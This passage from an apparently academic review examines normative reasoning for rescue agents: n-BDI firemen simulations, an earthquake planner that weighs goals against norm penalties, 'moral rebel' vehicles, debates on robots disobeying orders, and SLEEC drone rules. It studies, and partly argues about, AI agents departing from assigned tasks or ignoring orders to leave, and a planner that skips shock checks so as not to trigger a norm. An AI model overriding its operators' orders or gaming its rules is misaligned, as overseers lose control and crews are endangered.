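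The paper's definition divides the second term by 1 plus the *probability* of saving a victim, but its section on the simulation divides by 1 plus the *desire* to save victims. With a 50% chance of surviving and a 40% chance of saving a victim, the definition gives a willingness of 0.05 and the fireman stays, while the other formula gives 0.13 and it leaves. The paper does not specify which formula the simulator used.

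### Two readings of "risky, 0.5"

Criado and colleagues first describe the fireman as believing that the situation is "somehow risky", which sounds like a degree of truth, but later say he gives a 50% probability that the rescue is risky. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy Logic and Probability*, explain why the difference matters when an agent combines such values. The degree of truth of "p and q" can be a function of the degrees of p and q alone, whereas its probability also depends on how p and q are related.

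n-BDI multiplies the values, which is right for probabilities of independent events. But the salience of 0.64 measures importance, so it isn't a probability. Even if it were, the probability of both things together could lie anywhere from 0.14 to 0.5. Łukasiewicz's rule for "and" gives 0.14, and taking the lower of the two values gives 0.5. A relevance of 0.32 is therefore a design choice, and it would affect the fireman's decision if relevance counted in the test.

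Hájek and colleagues also combine the two ideas by treating the probability of a sharp statement as the degree of truth of a vague one, that the statement is "probable". The fireman's belief could then mean that "the rescue is probably risky" is half true. However, "risky" would need a sharp definition, which the abort norm doesn't provide.

The simulation defines risk as the share of squares around the fireman that are on fire, and the fireman sees those squares without error. This definition doesn't quite match either reading as described. Like the earlier function for methane, it converts an exact measurement into a degree. The fireman can't predict where the next fire will start, but it never has to cope with smoke or a faulty sensor. The simulation therefore provides little evidence that n-BDI suits agents with imperfect perception.

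### Five firemen on a grid

The simulated building is a square grid with sides of 3 to 10 squares. The fireman starts at the door, which can be as narrow as one square or as wide as a full side. Victims are at random positions, with at most two in the smallest building and 40 in the largest. One square is on fire at the start, and another random free square catches fire at each step.

The comparison involves five firemen:

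- The fireman without norms wanders until it finds a victim it can reach, carries the victim to the door, and goes back in. It stops when it has rescued everyone it can reach, or dies.
- The fireman with a fixed limit heads for the door when the share of burning squares around it passes a set level.
- The empathetic n-BDI fireman values its own survival and the victims' survival at 1.
- The cowardly n-BDI fireman values its own survival at 1 and the victims' at 0.5.
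- The brave n-BDI fireman values its own survival at 0.5 and the victims' at 1.

In the gateHouse example, these values would give the empathetic fireman a willingness of 0.13, the cowardly one 0.23 and the brave one −0.03, so the brave fireman would stay.

The n-BDI firemen base their estimated chance of saving a victim on the grid distance to the nearest visible one, and their estimated chance of getting out on the distance to the door. In both cases, a shorter distance gives a higher estimate. As Criado and colleagues describe them, these estimates don't account for flames between the fireman and the victim or door.

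The main comparison used thresholds chosen by running 1,000 simulations for each candidate, on random buildings of the same kinds. The fixed limit worked best at 0.31, which a fireman with eight neighbouring squares would exceed once three of them were burning. The n-BDI compliance threshold worked best at 0.08. That value came from simulations with the empathetic fireman, but the other two used it as well and might have done better with thresholds of their own.

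Both designs therefore have a fixed threshold, but the fixed-limit fireman applies it only to nearby flames, while the n-BDI fireman applies it mainly to its distance from the door and from the nearest victim. This makes it hard to tell whether n-BDI does better because it reasons about norms or because it uses more information. A fairer comparison would be with a simple rule such as "leave if the risk is above 0.31, unless you are carrying a victim or one is within three squares".

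The way new fires start in the simulation may also favour n-BDI. They appear at random on the grid, whereas real fire usually spreads from whatever is already burning. Nearby flames would probably be a better warning in a real building than in the simulation, which would help the fixed-limit fireman most.

### Results

Criado and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting of grid size, door size and number of victims. Success is meant to be the product of the two survival rates, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals:

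| Fireman | Success | Fireman survival | Victim survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without norms | 22.48 ± 0.64% | 22.49 ± 0.64% | 99.96 ± 0.04% |
| Fixed limit | 63.14 ± 1.14% | 79.16 ± 0.89% | 80.95 ± 1.26% |
| Empathetic n-BDI | 66.76 ± 0.62% | 76.80 ± 0.86% | 87.83 ± 0.43% |
| Cowardly n-BDI | 66.17 ± 0.57% | 79.80 ± 0.87% | 84.22 ± 0.56% |
| Brave n-BDI | 36.41 ± 0.76% | 36.46 ± 0.76% | 99.87 ± 0.05% |

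Any rule for leaving greatly improves the fireman's chance of survival, which is 22% without norms and 79% with the fixed limit. The further gain from n-BDI is small. The empathetic fireman's success is 3.6 percentage points (5.7% in relative terms) above the fixed limit's. Their confidence intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals for the empathetic and cowardly firemen do overlap, and the data don't clearly show which is better.

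Victim survival measures how many victims each fireman saves relative to the average number saved by the fireman without norms in the same kind of building, not relative to all victims. The fireman without norms therefore scores almost 100% despite usually dying. A victim whom no fireman could have reached doesn't lower any fireman's score.

The success figures also differ slightly from the products of the two survival rates. For the fixed limit, the product is 64.08% (80.95% × 79.16%) and the success figure is 63.14%. For the empathetic fireman, the product is 67.45% and the success figure is 66.76%. The simulator may have multiplied the rates for each setting and then averaged the products, which could explain the difference. The five firemen rank in the same order either way.

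### Multiplying survival rates

Multiplication penalises a fireman heavily if either survival rate is low, whatever the number of victims. Counting lives gives a very different ranking. Suppose the fireman without norms would save ten victims in a certain building, and apply the average rates from the table. The last column counts the fireman's survival as equal to that of nine victims, the value of L that gave a threshold of 10% in the earlier discussion of stakes:

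| Fireman | Average survivors, including the fireman | Score if the fireman counts as nine victims |
|---|---|---|
| Without norms | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| Fixed limit | 8.9 | 15.2 |
| Empathetic n-BDI | 9.6 | 15.7 |
| Cowardly n-BDI | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Brave n-BDI | 10.4 | 13.3 |

If every life counts equally, the brave fireman is best, and even the fireman without norms beats the empathetic one. If the fireman counts as nine victims, the order matches the published results. These figures are rough, because the survival rates are averages over buildings of very different sizes. But they show that the results don't establish which fireman a rescue service should choose. For example, a service sending in a cheap robot would have little reason to choose a design that brings the robot back more often but saves 12% fewer victims.

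Comparing the cowardly fireman with the fixed limit is more informative. The cowardly fireman saves more victims (84% against 81%) and survives about as often, within the margin of error, so it performs better whatever weight one gives to survival and to saving victims. The brave fireman saves nearly as many victims as the fireman without norms and survives more often (in 36% of rescues against 22%).

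But 0.31 is only one possible fixed limit, and a higher one would presumably save more victims and lose more firemen. To show that n-BDI is better in general, Criado and colleagues would have to report both survival rates for a range of fixed limits and check whether any limit matches each n-BDI fireman on both rates.

### Why the gain is small

Criado and colleagues attribute the small gain to having only one fireman in each rescue. They argue that with more firemen, more victims would survive and the advantage of n-BDI would grow. They did not simulate this because it would raise the problem of coordinating a team. Extra firemen might instead improve results more under the fixed limit than under n-BDI, because a fireman that leaves too early does less damage if a colleague can reach the victims it left behind.

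An earlier experiment suggests another explanation, which is that a well-chosen fixed limit already does most of the work. In a doctoral thesis on the same architecture, Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a similar building with sides of 3 to 15 squares, but set the thresholds at random instead of tuning them. The success rates were:

| Threshold | Fixed limit | n-BDI, equal values | n-BDI, cowardly | n-BDI, brave |
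|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 40.24% | 59.52% | 58.44% | 58.87% |
| Below 0.33 | 44.79% | 43.58% | 40.30% | 47.56% |
| 0.33 to 0.66 | 53.36% | 65.78% | 65.51% | 67.81% |
| Above 0.66 | 23.34% | 68.40% | 68.60% | 60.84% |

With random thresholds, the n-BDI fireman with equal values leads the fixed limit by 19 percentage points, compared with less than 4 when both thresholds are tuned. Most of the difference comes from high thresholds. A fireman that waits until two thirds of the squares around it are burning will often be trapped by then. At low thresholds, the fixed limit scores higher than two of the three n-BDI firemen, but its margin of error there is 19 points, so the order could easily be due to chance.

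n-BDI's practical advantage may therefore be that it does less badly when somebody chooses a poor threshold. That would be useful in a fire, where nobody can run 1,000 rehearsals in the same building to find a good one. But the evidence for this advantage is weaker than the table suggests, because a threshold of 0.7 on the share of burning squares isn't equivalent to 0.7 on n-BDI's internal score.

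The fireman in the thesis also follows different rules. It has a second norm, which permits it to continue when it is about to reach a victim, and its duty to abort ends when it leaves the building instead of when the fire is out. It leaves only if its willingness is positive and a combination of relevance and willingness reaches the threshold. The 2014 version dropped the permission and the combined test, and the published results don't show how much either contributed.

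### Variations and later work

The same group tried another way of setting the strength of a desire. Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013), in *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, replace the product with a symmetric sum, where r is relevance and w is willingness:

desire = rw / (1 − r − w + 2rw)

Two strong reasons now reinforce each other. If r and w are both 0.8, the desire is 0.94, whereas their product would be 0.64. At gateHouse, the desire would be about 0.07 instead of 0.04, which is still weak.

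That model, which uses a route-planning assistant for drivers as its example, also separates ignoring a norm from deliberately breaking it. With a threshold of 0.08, an agent would obey a norm if its willingness was above 0.08, ignore it between −0.08 and 0.08, and form a desire to violate it below −0.08. A fireman with a 50% chance of getting out and a 100% chance of saving a victim would have a willingness of −0.17, so it would form a desire to stay, whereas in n-BDI it would only have no desire to leave. The explicit desire would help an investigator distinguish a fireman that chose to break the rule from one that was indifferent to it.

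In the 2013 model, an agent's willingness to follow a norm depends on its own interests, the sanctions and rewards it expects, and emotions such as shame and hope. The model was designed to explain why people follow norms that nobody enforces, such as the abort norm.

Where a norm does have a sanction, n-BDI assumes that punishment is certain. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) lists n-BDI among the few architectures that handle enforcement explicitly, and contrasts it with a decision model by Fagundes and colleagues in which the agent considers the probability that a violation will be detected. Suppose firemen who stayed received a reprimand, and the gateHouse fireman's desire to avoid it were as strong as its desire to live. Its willingness to leave would rise from 0.13 to 0.67 if the reprimand were certain, but only to 0.22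 if its probability were 10%. Criado and colleagues note that n-BDI could use such probabilities if the agent had them.

Research on such agents has continued, but mostly in other settings. Yan and colleagues tested their own architecture on a production automation system. *Introducing norms in the reasoning cycle of emotional aware Jason agents* (2022) uses both norms and emotions to choose an agent's plans, and evaluates this approach on a social network. Both sets of fire-rescue results described here come from the team that designed n-BDI.

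Other extensions cover what the simulation left out. *Reasoning about constitutive norms in BDI agents* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2013) covers norms that define what counts as what within an institution. A fire department could use one to define which observations count as "risky", and later change that definition without rewriting the abort norm. Criado has also proposed a way for an agent to rank competing norms by how well they fit with one another and with its beliefs and desires. The fireman in the 2014 simulation did not need such a ranking because it had only one norm and received no orders.

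## Planning when rules, orders and rescue goals conflict

Responders usually have several goals and norms at once, and often an order given before anyone knew all the facts. If an agent can't satisfy all of them, it needs a way to decide which to give up. It can do this before the mission, by comparing whole plans, or during it, by changing the current plan.

### A planner for an earthquake

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents*, describe a planner that proposes courses of action to the people in charge after an earthquake. They want to run a hospital, which the planner values at 25, and to organise a survivors' camp, which it values at 18. The hospital needs medics, water and medicine. The camp needs a secured area and a shelter. There are two norms:

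- Do not start building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock. A violation costs 5.
- After detecting poison in the water, stop distributing it. A violation costs 10.

In the informal description of the second norm, the water is off for 2 time units, but in the formal version, the agent has 2 time units to start turning it off.

Every action has a duration, preconditions that must hold until it ends, and effects that appear when it ends. For example, evacuating the area takes 5 time units and is possible only after the agent has detected a shock. Securing the area takes 3 and requires that it has been evacuated.

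The planner uses answer set programming, in which a programmer describes what counts as a solution and a general-purpose solver finds the solutions. The program allows any action to start at any time, up to a limit of 13 units in this example. It then discards every schedule in which a precondition fails, two actions start at the same moment, clashing actions overlap, or no goal is achieved. For each remaining plan, it calculates:

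utility = value of goals achieved − cost of norm instances violated

The solver returns a plan with the highest utility. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* proves that the general translation into a program yields exactly the plans that fit the formal definition.

### The best plan avoids looking for shocks

This is the plan with the highest utility:

| Time | Action | Result |
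|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Detect a shock | No building may start before time 4 |
| 1 to 6 | Evacuate the area | The area is empty |
| 3 to 6 | Fetch medicine | The hospital can run (+25) |
| 6 to 9 | Secure the area | The site is ready |
| 9 to 13 | Build the shelter | The camp is complete (+18) |

The ban on building has ended well before time 9, so the plan violates nothing and is worth 43.

A second plan has the same steps but also checks for shocks at times 7 and 8. Each check takes one unit of time and creates its own ban, so the bans last until times 11 and 12. Building still starts at time 9 and violates both bans, so the plan is worth 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33. A third plan achieves only the hospital goal and is worth 25.

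The best plan beats the second by 10 points because it doesn't check for shocks just before building. Skipping the check doesn't make the ground safer, but the norm takes effect only when the agent detects a shock. The model also assumes that every check finds one. Once the evacuation has begun, another check can't raise the plan's utility and may lower it, so a norm that should protect builders from aftershocks can lead the planner to choose plans that don't check for them.

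An agent that checked at time 8 and respected the ban would start building at time 12 and finish at time 16, beyond the 13-unit limit. With a longer limit, this plan would also be worth 43, because the formula doesn't penalize time, but it would not rank above the plan without the check. A designer could add a duty to check for shocks after securing the area, with a penalty for skipping it. Full compliance would then take 17 units.

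Another flaw in the example is that its formal description allows building only if no shock has been detected. Evacuation requires a detected shock, and no action in the model clears one, so nobody could build the shelter and the best plan would be worth 25. The published program omits this precondition. The description represents the same danger as both a norm and a physical limit.

### When the penalty is too small

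The planner prevents clashing actions, such as evacuating an area and building on it, from overlapping. Any other conflict only lowers the utility of the plans it affects. The planner doesn't detect conflicts between goals and norms as such, and the full edition leaves identifying them to future work.

This approach is more flexible than an earlier one by some of the same researchers, which assumed that no plan could achieve two logically inconsistent goals. The newer planner can achieve them at different times. For instance, the hospital needs water, but the poison norm requires the agent to turn it off. If the medicine arrives at time 3 and the agent begins to turn off the water then, it earns all 25 points for the hospital and incurs no penalty. However, a goal counts as achieved even if its requirements hold only briefly, so the agent earns full points for a hospital that runs for one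 time unit on poisoned water.

If the agent tests the water first and detects poison at time 1, it can't both obey the norm and achieve the hospital goal. To obey, it must start turning off the water by time 2, which leaves no water from time 3. It can't start fetching medicine before time 1, so the medicine arrives at time 4 at the earliest, after the water is off. Obeying the norm therefore loses the hospital goal, worth 25, while breaking it incurs a penalty of 10, so the planner leaves the poisoned water running. The penalty applies only once, and the obligation ends when the agent violates it (in Governatori's terms, it isn't perdurant), so the planner never has a reason to turn off the water later.

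A penalty above 25 would solve this case, but a second goal that needed water could outweigh it again. If no combination of goals should justify violating a norm, the designer can replace its penalty with a constraint that discards every plan that violates the norm. Answer set programming can express such a constraint in one line, so the same planner can penalize violations of the shelter norm and rule out violations of the poison norm.

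Shams and colleagues also describe how an agent could replan when circumstances change, but their program doesn't do this. After an earthquake, a single unexpected aftershock could therefore make its best plan useless.

### Five rescuers and one assigned victim

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, study agents that change their plans during a rescue. A user assigns a simulated rescue vehicle one victim, called John in the paper's example, and the vehicle may come across others on the way. The paper uses "moral rebellion" for a departure from the assigned task on moral grounds. It compares five agents:

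| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian-deontic (UD) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five start with the assigned task and have the same planning abilities. They differ in their *repair rules*, which change the list of remaining steps while the vehicle is moving.

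The utilitarian agent considers a repair when its next step is a movement and it has room for another victim. It looks for a waiting victim within five cells who is not in a hazard zone, and imagines the state in which it has just picked that victim up. It then compares this state with the present one, using the formula:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

If the imagined state scores higher, the agent goes to the new victim first and then rebuilds the rest of its plan.

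The deontic agent examines only its next step. If another possible step leads to a preferable state, here one outside a hazard zone, it takes that step instead. The UD agent uses the utilitarian comparison but accepts only repairs that the hazard norm allows. The dutiful agent adds a third test, CanStillSucceed, which checks whether the agent could still reach the assigned victim in time after the detour. It makes at most one such detour per mission.

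The utilitarian agent is not purely utilitarian, because its repair rule excludes extra victims inside hazard zones even when rescuing them would raise the score. The agent can drive through a hazard to reach somebody on safe ground, but it won't make a detour for somebody trapped in the hazard.

### Why looking one pick-up ahead can cost a life

Picking up a victim adds 50 points. A five-cell trip takes 5 units of time on clear ground, or 30 if every cell is hazardous and hazards slow the vehicle. Unless someone's deadline passes during the trip, the utilitarian agent will therefore accept almost any detour its rule lets it consider.

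Suppose the vehicle comes to a street from the north. John is 3 cells to the west and Sheila is 5 cells to the east, on the way to the safe haven. Both will die in 12 time units. If the vehicle turns west, it reaches John after 3 units and Sheila after 11, and saves both. Ignoring the other victims, the score has risen by 100 − 11 = 89 by the time it picks up Sheila.

The utilitarian agent turns east because picking up Sheila first gives an immediate gain of 50 − 5 = 45. It is then 8 cells from John, who has 7 units left. When he dies, the total change in the score is 50 − 100 − 12 = −62. The formula includes the penalty for a death, but the agent applies the formula to a state in which John is still alive. The UD agent makes the same mistake. The dutiful agent turns west because it would take 13 units to reach John if it went to Sheila first, and it can pick her up on the way back.

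The dutiful agent's test has a different weakness. As written, it lets the agent help somebody else only if the agent can still save the assigned victim afterwards. If the vehicle already can't reach John in time to save him, every detour fails the test, and the vehicle has to pass other victims on its way to him. A better test would rule out a detour only when the detour itself would make the assigned rescue impossible. This would also fit the paper's aim of preserving commitments that remain feasible.

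The calculation must also be accurate. A detour that leaves one unit to spare passes the test, but on a real street one blocked junction could use up that margin.

### Replacing a step without replanning

The deontic repair changes one step and keeps the rest of the list. Suppose the list is "east, east, north, pick up", and the first cell to the east is on fire. The agent replaces the first "east" with "north" and then follows the remaining steps. Even if it meets no more hazards, it ends up one cell too far west and one too far north, where there is nobody to pick up.

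The simulated deontic agent usually reaches its victim, so the program presumably recalculates the route somewhere, but the printed rule does not include this step. Even with recalculation, looking only one step ahead may not be enough. A vehicle in a dead end formed by two hazard zones could back up, head for the victim again, and repeat this until time ran out.

If every available step leads into a hazard, no alternative is preferable, so under this rule the agent takes its original step. This seems sensible for a surrounded vehicle, which would have no permitted move under a fixed prohibition.

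### What happened in the simulations

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each agent on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map was a 20 × 20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 × 4 cells, and a safe haven in the lower right corner. The vehicle could carry two victims at a time and had to reach each victim within 45 time units. In one condition, entering a hazardous cell took 6 units instead of 1. In the other, it took no extra time but still counted as a norm violation.

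| Agent | Assigned victim saved, slow hazards | Assigned victim saved, no delay |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| UD | Low, but above utilitarian | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The three agents with the hazard norm never violated it. The dutiful agent also rescued the most victims on average when hazards slowed the vehicle. Without the delay, it rescued 1.540 victims per mission, about 13% more than the UD agent's 1.361.

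When hazards were slow to cross, the deontic agent beat the amoral one, which pursues only the assignment. Driving straight across a zone adds 20 units of delay, while going round an isolated zone adds at most 4 moves, so the rule against entering hazards also led the deontic agent to take faster routes. Once the delay was removed, the amoral agent saved every assigned victim, while the deontic agent still lost about 19%.

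Those losses probably occurred because the agents, to achieve perfect compliance, abandoned nearly every assigned victim who was inside a fire or flood zone. Five randomly placed zones cover about 18% of the grid on average, allowing for overlaps, so abandoning the victims inside them would produce about as many failures as occurred. Shortage of time is unlikely to explain many of the losses, because if the vehicle moves only along rows and columns, the longest direct trip on the grid is 38 moves, well within the deadline. The paper doesn't report where the unrescued victims were, so this explanation is an inference.

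The simulation can't show whether the norm is worth that loss, because hazards never damage the vehicle or hurt anyone on board. In the condition without delays, the ban therefore protects nothing. But in Criado and colleagues' simulation, the fireman could die.

The comparison between the dutiful and UD agents is more useful, but it doesn't isolate the value of protecting the assignment, because the dutiful agent is also limited to one detour. That limit keeps a place in the vehicle free for John, whereas the UD agent can fill both places with other victims. Some of the 30-point gap in assigned rescues may therefore come from the limit and not from checking John's deadline. Testing a UD agent with the same limit would show how much.

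Muñoz-Avila and colleagues could also have tested an agent that protects the assignment but ignores the hazard norm. Without delays, it might save nearly every assigned victim and some others as well. The conclusion that the dutiful agent has the best overall balance depends on how much one values having no norm violations.

### Costs and fixed limits

The two simulations treat rule violations differently. In the earthquake planner, a violation is a penalty that a sufficiently valuable goal can outweigh, whereas for the UD and dutiful agents, the hazard norm rules out a detour before they weigh any options.

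Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, point out that a sanction can serve as compensation or as a deterrent. A library fine is compensation because paying it makes up for the late return. The earthquake planner's penalties could be either. If the 5 points for building too soon represent the expected harm to the builders, it makes sense to subtract them from the camp's value. If they are a fine, the planner may put builders in danger just because the camp is worth more than the fine.

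Fixed limits avoid this problem, but they can defeat their own purpose. Bench-Capon and Modgil give the example of bollards that keep vehicles out of a park to protect the people in it. If somebody has a heart attack there, the bollards also keep out the ambulance. A designer can prove that universal compliance gives the desired result in every situation in the model, but the proof doesn't cover situations the designer left out. A regimented abort rule could fail in the same way, by making a robot leave while it is holding a door open for a crew.

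A defender of fixed limits can reply that the park needs removable bollards and the robot needs an exception for doors. Bench-Capon and Modgil answer that nobody can list every exception in advance. They are right, but that doesn't show an agent will do better by using its own judgement. People also designed its method of judging, which may fail in the same unforeseen situations. The argument against fixed limits is strongest when the agent can recognise that a rule is defeating its own purpose, as an ambulance driver at the bollards can.

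### Reasoning from values

Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to be able to work out what to do without relying on norms. They draw on the philosopher R. M. Hare, who regarded moral principles as conclusions that people reach by careful thought and then reuse to save time. Most situations don't call for fresh thought, but an unusual one may.

In one method, the designer lists the possible states and actions and labels each action with the values it promotes or demotes. Each promoted value gives an argument for the action, and each demoted value gives an argument against it. The agent ranks the values, and an objection fails if the value behind it ranks below the value behind the original argument. The agent then acts on the arguments that survive.

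Their traffic example shows that an agent that decides to break a rule must still choose how to break it. A parked car blocks the driver's lane while another car approaches. Each car can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 combinations. The driver keeps to the lane rule in 15 of them and breaks it in 10, either by changing lane or by mounting the pavement. Only mounting the pavement endangers pedestrians. Likewise, a robot that disobeys an order to leave could wait just inside the door or go further in.

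The designer still has to find an acceptable ordering of values. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest inferring it from court decisions and from stories with a moral, such as the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant has stored food for the winter, and the grasshopper, who sang all summer, asks for some. If the ant refuses because it ranks its own pleasure above the grasshopper's life, its ordering is unacceptable, but the case is less clear if it refuses for the sake of justice. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that several orderings may be reasonable and that some variety among agents may be useful.

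An ordering of values is often not enough to decide what to do in a rescue. Staying in a burning building may save a victim's life, while leaving may save the lives of the crew who would otherwise have to come in. Both options serve the same value, life, and Bench-Capon and Modgil hold that it should not matter whose life is at stake. Like dominance act utilitarianism, the ordering also ignores probabilities, so the agent would still need estimates like those behind the B/(B + L) threshold.

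### Justifying a departure to others

Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, ask instead whether an agent could justify its violation to other people. They adapt the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who identified three standards for judging what people say in public. Suppose a robot ignores an order to leave because it believes that a child is behind the next door. Its justification has to pass three tests:

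- *Objective:* was there a child behind the door?
- *Subjective:* did the robot believe so when it decided to stay?
- *Practical:* was staying right in the circumstances, given the danger to the crew?

If the robot mistook a hot pipe for a child, its explanation passes the subjective test but fails the objective one. Singh and Singh looked for cases in which a court excused a professional who broke a rule because of a mistaken belief about a client's interests, and found no clear example. They infer that the law requires professionals to judge those interests correctly. A fire department's robot should probably meet the same standard, which would mean checking more carefully before it disobeys than before it obeys.

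Singh and Singh use court decisions because they come from real disputes that both sides argued at length. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a stranger's dock. The owner's employee untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The court held that necessity justified using the dock without permission. In *Tarasoff*, a patient told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The psychiatrist had told campus police but hadn't warned her or her parents. The court allowed the parents to sue the psychiatrist, despite the usual duty of confidentiality.

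Singh and Singh also conclude from *Palsgraf* that an agent has no duty to break a norm if it can't foresee the harm that compliance will cause. In that case, railway employees helped a man onto a train and he dropped a package. The fireworks inside exploded and toppled a scale onto a woman further along the platform. The court held that the railway was not negligent because its employees could not have foreseen the injury. By the same reasoning, a robot that obeys an order to leave would not be at fault for abandoning a victim whom its sensors could not detect.

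To put this into software, Singh and Singh propose a standard pattern of argument: an agent ought to protect its client's interest, breaking a certain norm is one way to do so, and therefore the agent should break the norm. The argument is designed to be open to challenge, and questions based on the three tests can defeat it. If an agent's reasons conflict, the software needs further questions about how to balance them, which Singh and Singh leave to designers in each field. They suggest asking a person about difficult cases, but this may take too long at a fire.

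Some of the legal examples also fit the theory poorly. The ban on smoking in aircraft is cited as a justified departure in the public interest, but an authority made that rule, so it doesn't show when somebody else may break one.

### The case for obeying orders

A rescue crew plans around what a robot will do. If the commander orders everyone out and the robot stays, another crew may enter to find it or delay spraying water because it is still inside. These risks and delays affect people who had no part in the robot's decision, and the robot may have no information about them.

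An order can also contain information. Suppose a robot estimates a 10% chance that the roof will collapse. Its threshold for leaving is 20%, the figure calculated earlier for a rescuer with a 25% chance of saving a victim. The commander then orders everyone out. Suppose commanders give that order in 90% of cases where the roof is about to fall and in 10% of cases where it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the robot's estimate should become:

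(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

By its own standard, the robot should now leave. If it treated the order only as a rule with a penalty, it would keep the 10% estimate and miss the most useful information the order could provide. The calculation assumes that the commander has evidence the robot lacks, such as a view of the roof from outside. If the commander was relying on the robot's camera, the order should change the robot's estimate much less.

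Another reason for obedience is that somebody has to be responsible for the choice. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, discuss a care robot whose user tells it not to give a dose of medicine. Obeying respects the user's autonomy, but if the medicine is critical, missing the dose could cause harm. In their approach, people settle such conflicts beforehand, and the robot follows the resulting rule. The rule has defeaters, which are circumstances that cancel it or change what it requires. For example, the robot might respect a refusal unless the medicine is critical.

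Townsend and colleagues ask the people who make these choices to use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" by imagining that they don't know what position they will have in society. For an abort order, they would not know whether they were the trapped victim, a firefighter in the next room, or the commander. They might agree on a rule such as "leave when ordered, unless obeying would mean putting down a victim you are carrying". The commander could then know in advance when the robot would disobey an order, and investigators would know who had approved the exception.

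### Replies to the case for obedience

Defenders of disobedience can accept the need for predictability. The dutiful agent leaves its direct route only once, and only while the assigned rescue remains possible. A crew could learn that rule and plan for it. Obedience can also have unpredictable results if the commander doesn't know what the robot has found, such as a victim behind a closed door.

Singh and Singh go further and argue that justified deviation shows an agent's benevolence and integrity better than blind compliance does. That may be true when people review the incident afterwards, but a firefighter has to decide during the incident whether to follow a robot into a corridor, and a reason the crew hasn't heard is little help in coordinating them. If the radio works, the robot should therefore announce what it intends to do and why before it departs from an order.

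The argument from the commander's wider view also has limits, because the robot may have newer information than the commander, particularly if the order was based on a floor plan that no longer matches the building. Such information is first of all a reason to report it and ask whether the order still stands. Disobedience is easier to defend when the robot can't get an answer, the harm is close and likely, and the commander could not have known about it.

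Prior human approval also has a gap, because people can only write defeaters for situations they think of. Bench-Capon and Modgil would let the agent reason further when no defeater applies. This seems reasonable for low-stakes choices, but obedience looks like the better default when a robot is ordered to abandon a building, since its reasoning is least reliable in situations its designers didn't imagine.

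The default need not be the same for every order. If a robot wrongly refuses to enter a building, the commander can see it at the door and send another, but if it wrongly refuses to come out, a crew may follow it into danger. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested agents that departed from an assignment, but none of the agents received an order to stop. Their results offer some support for letting a rescuer collect a second victim on the way to the first, but none for letting it ignore an order to get out.

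## Writing rules for a firefighting drone and checking them for conflicts

People can settle a conflict between rules before a mission only if they know it exists. A lawyer, an ethicist and an engineer may each write a sensible rule for the same machine, yet the machine may be unable to follow all three. Researchers at the University of York have developed SLEEC, a language for writing such rules, and software that searches the rules for conflicts. SLEEC is named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it is meant to express.

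In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) show how to write rules for a firefighting drone and check them for conflicts. The drone looks for a fire at a warehouse, reports its location to a human operator, and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. Its alarm sounds when the battery runs low, and its camera may film bystanders, so it needs rules about noise and privacy as well as fire.

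### From principles to rules

The experts begin with principles and write the formal rules later. Mirani, in *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, summarises a five-step method that Townsend and others published in 2022:

1. List the norms and principles that bear on the machine's job, such as privacy and avoiding harm.
2. Compare them with what the machine can sense and do. A camera can invade privacy, for example, and a loudspeaker can warn people.
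3. Identify specific concerns, such as filming a bystander.
4. Decide which norm should prevail when two of them conflict.
5. Label each rule with the kinds of norm behind it, and check it against the other concerns.

The experts repeat the last three steps until nobody has another exception to add.

A machine can't observe a principle such as autonomy, so the experts have to choose something it can observe. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a care robot that finds its user on the floor. The robot can ask whether the user agrees to a call for help, and that agreement stands in for the user's autonomy. At this stage the experts may find that the machine lacks an ability it needs, or has one it would be better without. If no combination of abilities and rules is acceptable,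 Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project and count that as a good outcome.

### The clauses of a SLEEC rule

A rule refers to events and measures. An event happens at one instant. Examples are the battery becoming critical (BatteryCritical), the operator starting the camera (CameraStart), and the drone sounding its alarm (SoundAlarm) or heading home (GoHome). A measure is a value the drone can look up at any moment, such as the air temperature or whether a person is nearby.

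"When" gives the event that triggers a rule, and "then" gives the required response. "Within" sets a time limit. "Otherwise" gives a fallback in case the drone misses the deadline, and "unless" introduces a defeater. The first three rules for the drone are:

| Rule | In SLEEC | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm | If filming starts while somebody is near, warn them |
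| Rule 2 | when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds | Give that warning within two seconds |
| Rule 3 | when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes | After sounding the alarm, don't go home for five minutes |

Rule 3 exists because the operators may be in the home area, where a drone's loud alarm would disturb them. A longer version of Rule 2 ends with "otherwise GoHome", so that a drone with a broken loudspeaker leaves.

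Rule 4 has two defeaters:

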